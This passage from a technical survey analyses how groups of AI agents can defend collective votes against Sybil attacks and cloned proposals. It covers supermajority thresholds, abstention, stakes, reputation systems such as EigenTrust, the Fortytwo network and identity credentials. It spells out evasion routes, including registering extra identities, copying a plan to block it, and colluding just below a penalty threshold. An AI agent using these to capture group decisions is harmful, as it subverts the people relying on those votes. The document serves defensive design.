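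In the ten-agent vote, the effect of extra identities depends on which plan is in force. Nine agents prefer A, and the tenth prefers B and registers m extra identities. The safe threshold for replacing the current plan is then more than 5 + m votes. If A is the current plan, B gets only 1 + m votes and can never replace it. If B is the current plan, A has nine votes and fails once m reaches 4. Under simple majority rule, the tenth agent would need eight extra identities to block A with a tie. The supermajority therefore stops the attacker from imposing a new plan but lets it keep the old one with half as many extra identities.

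This design avoids Conitzer's theorem by favouring one option, as the false-name-proof rules with a default option do. Unlike those rules, it leaves an incentive to create identities, because each extra identity makes a change harder to pass.

#### How many Sybils are there?

The group has to set the threshold before it knows how many Sybils will vote. If it assumes 10% and the real share is 20%, a proposal passes with 56 of 100 votes, which could come from 20 Sybils and 36 of the 80 honest voters. If it assumes 30% and there are no Sybils, a minority of 35% can block any change.

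Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a safety margin. If ten of 100 sampled identities are Sybils, the true share could easily be 16%, so a cautious group would require 58% instead of 55%. Their example check, looking at a voter's Facebook profile, would reveal little about an AI agent. An attacker can also register more identities after the sample, unless the group closes registration first.

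#### What abstention changes

Sybils are harder to resist when honest voters abstain. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) give an example in which three honest voters support the status quo and two Sybils oppose it. If two of the honest voters abstain, the Sybils win by two votes to one.

Their solution adds virtual votes for the status quo. In the example with 100 identities and 20 Sybils, suppose 20 honest voters abstain. In the worst case for safety, all of them support the status quo, so a proposal needs the support of 41 of the 80 honest voters. Because the 20 Sybils might also vote for it, it must get more than 60 votes. But only 60 honest voters are taking part, so they can't pass anything the Sybils oppose.

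In general, a proposal needs the support of more than (1 + σ)/2 of all identities, including those that abstain. If μ is the share of all identities that belong to honest abstainers, the active honest voters can reach this threshold only if

3σ + 2μ < 1.

Meir and colleagues proved that no rule can be both safe and live when this condition fails. They give 20% Sybils with 20% abstaining as a case that works, but it narrowly fails because the left side of the condition is exactly 1. With 10% Sybils, abstention must stay below 35%.

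The condition is easier to meet if the abstainers are a random sample of the honest voters. In a large population, active and abstaining honest voters then have the same opinions on average, and the condition becomes 3σ + μ < 1. With 20% Sybils, the group can tolerate almost 40% abstention instead of almost 20%.

Abstention may be a smaller problem for software agents than for people, since voting takes an agent little effort. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. But an attacker might force honest agents offline before a vote, and those absences would not be random.

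#### Votes on a number

Virtual votes also work when the group chooses a number by taking the median. In the earlier spending-limit example, nine agents want $100 and one wants $20. Suppose the current limit is $60 and the agent that wants $20 registers three more identities. The group adds three virtual votes for $60, and the median of all 16 votes is still $100. With nine extra identities and nine virtual votes, the median is $60, so the attacker blocks the increase but can't reduce the limit.

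Unlike the false-name-proof rule with a default amount, virtual votes let a large honest majority move the limit even if one agent disagrees, as long as the group has a good estimate of the number of Sybils.

#### Several proposals at once

Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo should be on every ballot. Otherwise, whoever draws up the list of proposals can force a change that most voters don't want. They cite an example with nine voters and a status quo s:

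| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a > s > b > c |
| 4 | c > s > a > b |
| 2 | b > s > c > a |

Plurality elects c, although five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to c.

Shahaf and colleagues limit Sybils in such a vote by first keeping only the proposals that beat the status quo by the required supermajority. One of these wins if it beats every other remaining proposal by the same supermajority. If none does, the status quo stays under the conservative version of the rule.

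This protection against extra voters can let an attacker block a plan by copying it. Suppose 80 honest voters prefer plan A to the status quo, 20 Sybils oppose it, and a winner needs more than 60% of the vote. Plan A wins by 80 to 20. The attacker then submits a copy, A′, that honest voters can't distinguish from A. If half of them and all the Sybils rank A′ above A, A′ beats A by 60 to 40. A′ is one vote short of the required supermajority, so neither version wins and the status quo stays.

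A and A′ are exact clones here because every voter ranks them together. The rule is therefore not independent of clones, even though it is safe against Sybils. The rule satisfies liveness only in the sense that the honest voters could agree in advance to rank A first.

### Requiring a stake

Groups can also require agents to put down a deposit before they gain influence. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that when a certain number of agents must approve an action, an attacker can start seemingly independent agents to supply the approvals. Its suggested defences include a stake, a deposit that an agent loses if it provably approves something malicious.

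If each identity must put down the same deposit to get one vote, extra votes require extra money. But the attacker gets the deposit back unless the group can prove misconduct, and voting for one's own plan is not misconduct. At 5% annual interest, tying up a $100 deposit for a day costs about 1.4 cents, so the tenth agent could register nine more identities for about 12 cents if it has $900 available. A group that uses Wagman and Conitzer's rules for costly votes should count the 12 cents as the cost, not the $900.

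If votes are instead proportional to the stake, an agent gains nothing by splitting its money among identities. An agent with $1,000 has the same influence through one identity as through ten, and either way it outvotes nine agents with $100 each. This solves the Sybil problem by giving up equal votes, which favors wealthier agents.

### Making agents earn influence

Reputation systems give little weight to newcomers and more to agents with a good record. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes such a system for deciding what goes into a knowledge base shared by AI agents. Newcomers have the lowest weight and can't review contributions. After enough interactions with good results, they become established and can review. Trusted agents can also dispute entries that the group has already accepted.

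An agent's weight combines two scores. The first is the share of its past contributions and votes that turned out well, with older results counting less. The second is based on EigenTrust, which passes trust from agent to agent, starting with a few that the administrators endorse. A cluster of Sybils can't raise its total trust by having its members endorse one another, because new trust has to come from outside the cluster. The agents endorsed by the administrators serve as Douceur's trusted authority.

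#### A bound that grows with the attack

Johnson argues that m extra identities add at most an amount proportional to m × w, where w is a newcomer's weight. This limits each identity's influence, but an attacker with enough identities can still win. If a trusted agent had a weight of 1 and a newcomer 0.01, 901 newcomers would outvote nine trusted agents.

Johnson acknowledges this problem. An attacker can create thousands of agents with a program, and a patient one can wait until its identities become established. The system caps each identity's weight, but an attacker can avoid the cap by spreading influence over several identities. Johnson therefore calls for additional measures, such as registration costs for operators and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

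Reputation also favours agents with more computing power, because they can take part more often. Since an agent's score rises when it votes with the weighted majority, attackers who gained that majority would earn reputation for their bad votes.

#### What the simulation tested

Johnson simulated 100 agents reviewing 1,000 contributions. In the milder scenario, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% malicious, and in the harsher one, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. The rest were lazy, broken, strategic, eager to agree with high-reputation agents, or waiting to exploit the trust they had built. The table shows the share of accepted contributions that were good.

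| Method | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without secret ballots | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more than reputation did. The number of agents in the simulation was fixed, so attackers could not add identities. The results therefore support reputation as a defence against a limited number of bad agents, but not against a Sybil attack.

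The system also compares each new contribution with existing ones and rejects any that are too similar, which defends against copied options unless the attacker rewords them.

### When every agent both answers and votes

In the Fortytwo network (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025), each AI model (a "node") answers a question and then compares pairs of other nodes' answers. A version of the Bradley-Terry model combines the comparisons, giving more weight to nodes with a better reputation. Each extra identity adds both an option and a vote, the combination that makes a Borda count easiest to capture.

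#### The defences

The network has four main defences:

- **Entry tests:** A new node must answer test questions in its chosen fields. The computing this takes serves as its stake.
- **No self-ranking:** A node can't compare its own answer with others.
- **Collusion penalties:** If one node ranks another's answers in the top half unusually often, its comparisons lose weight.
- **Slashing:** If a node's reputation falls too low, the network resets it to zero, and the node must pass the tests again.

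The ban on self-ranking works for each identity, but not for each owner. Two identities with the same owner can rank each other's answers.

The collusion penalty is meant to catch this. With 35 nodes, a node that ranks at random would put another node's answer in the top half about 51% of the time. The penalty typically begins at 1.2 times this rate, or 62%. At the low end of the suggested range of penalty strengths, a node that always supports its partner keeps only about 2% of its weight in that pair. But partners that support each other 60% of the time avoid the penalty, and honest nodes on the same model might agree often enough to trigger it.

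Douceur's objection to testing identities at different times applies to the entry tests, because one machine could qualify many identities one after another. Each identity must also keep answering and ranking, but a single model could do this for several identities and reword its answers.

#### The results

Fortytwo answered 85.90% of 198 graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 68.69% for a majority vote among the same models. Reputation explains little of this difference, because removing the reputation weights lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points in a separate test. The full system used about 40 times as much computing as a single model.

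Larin and colleagues also replaced some nodes with ones that ranked randomly or maliciously. They say reputation lets the network tolerate more faulty nodes than the classical limit of one third. But the usable results they report, with accuracy above 70%, extend only to 30% faulty nodes, which is below that limit.

The evidence on Sybils comes from a simulation of costs, in which an attacker with several identities couldn't make a profit if the collusion penalty was strong and the entry tests cost far more than taking part. The calculation counts only payments from the network as the attacker's gain, but an agent that wants a particular plan to win may be willing to lose money on its identities.

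The paper also presents a 0.12 percentage point drop in accuracy as evidence of resistance to malicious prompts. The questions in that test contained irrelevant text, such as a remark about a cat on a roof, not an attempt to manipulate the vote.

### Tying agents to people and companies

Credentials provide the authority that Douceur considered necessary. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) links every agent to a verified legal entity. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show someone passed an identity check without revealing their documents. One verified company might still run a thousand agents, so to limit votes, the group must also count all agents with the same owner as one voter.

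For votes among principals, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that let people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An AI agent couldn't qualify for one, but its principal could authorise it to vote on their behalf. A credential can also produce the same pseudonym whenever its owner uses it in a particular group, so the group can recognise a second vote without learning the owner's name.

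These systems still have to decide who can get a credential. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) sets the standard that any real person should be able to take part, regardless of nationality, wealth or connections. A system that requires a passport or a registered company doesn't meet this standard. Entry tests can also exclude people, because someone who can afford only a weak model might lose their vote if the model fails the test.

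The same paper says that voting systems should protect people from coercion and that almost all electronic ones fail to. Agents could make this worse, because a person who sells or lends a credential doesn't have to cast the vote if the buyer's agent can do it.

Privacy also conflicts with the other goals. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes a trilemma between preventing Sybils, letting people create identities without a central authority, and protecting personal information. Douceur's argument helps explain the trilemma, because a network without an authority needs other evidence that two identities belong to different people, and that evidence often reveals something about them.

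Reliably verifying owners also doesn't make their agents' opinions independent. The agents of ten verified owners may all rely on the same document, which is the problem Bara studied.

### How the defences compare

The table compares these designs with the voting rules and similarity weights from earlier sections. "Similarity weighting" means a Borda count that discounts similar options, and "supermajority" means the rule of Shahaf and colleagues.

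| Defence | Exact copies of options | Near-copies | Extra voters | What the group must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Can change the winner | Can change the winner | No protection, and copies multiply their effect | Nobody with a stake in the result can add options |
| Clone-independent rules | No effect on whether a version wins | Often fail, but can change the winner in some profiles | No protection | Each ballot comes from a separate voter |
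| Similarity weighting | Limited effect | Limited effect, unless the copies seem different enough | No protection | A measure of similarity that attackers can't exploit |
| Supermajority | Can block a change, but can't force one | Can block a change, but can't force one | Can't force a change, but can block one | An upper limit on the share of Sybils, and an acceptable status quo |
| Identity checks or stake | No protection | No protection | Fewer or more expensive | A trusted issuer, or the attacker's budget |

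#### Which defences complement each other

Clone-independent rules and identity checks protect against different attacks. If the ten-agent vote uses the Schulze method and allows one vote per owner, neither nine worse copies of B nor nine extra identities can defeat A. Under the Borda count, B's owner could still win with nine copies of B, so the vote would need similarity weights as well as the identity check.

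Identity checks also work well alongside a supermajority rule, even though both address the problem of extra voters. Suppose a group has 60 honest voters and 40 Sybils. No threshold is both safe and live, because the Sybils' share is above one third. If a check removes 30 of the Sybils, the remaining 10 make up 14% of the voters. A proposal then needs 41 of the 70 votes, which the honest voters can supply alone.

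Combining a supermajority with a clone-independent rule takes more care, since a copy could block plan A under the conservative rule. Schulze describes a version of the Schulze method with a supermajority requirement. A proposal can replace the status quo only if it has the required supermajority against the status quo and would also defeat the status quo under the ordinary Schulze comparison of paths. It doesn't need a supermajority against other proposals. In the earlier example, both versions of A qualify, so one of them wins.

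This version gives Sybils some influence over which proposal wins. Suppose all 80 honest voters prefer both A and C to the status quo, and they prefer A to C by 45 to 35. If the 20 Sybils rank C first, C beats A by 55 to 45 and wins. The conservative rule would prevent this, but only by keeping the status quo, which all 80 honest voters like least. With a 60% threshold, the Schulze version can elect a proposal only if a majority of the honest voters prefers it to the status quo.
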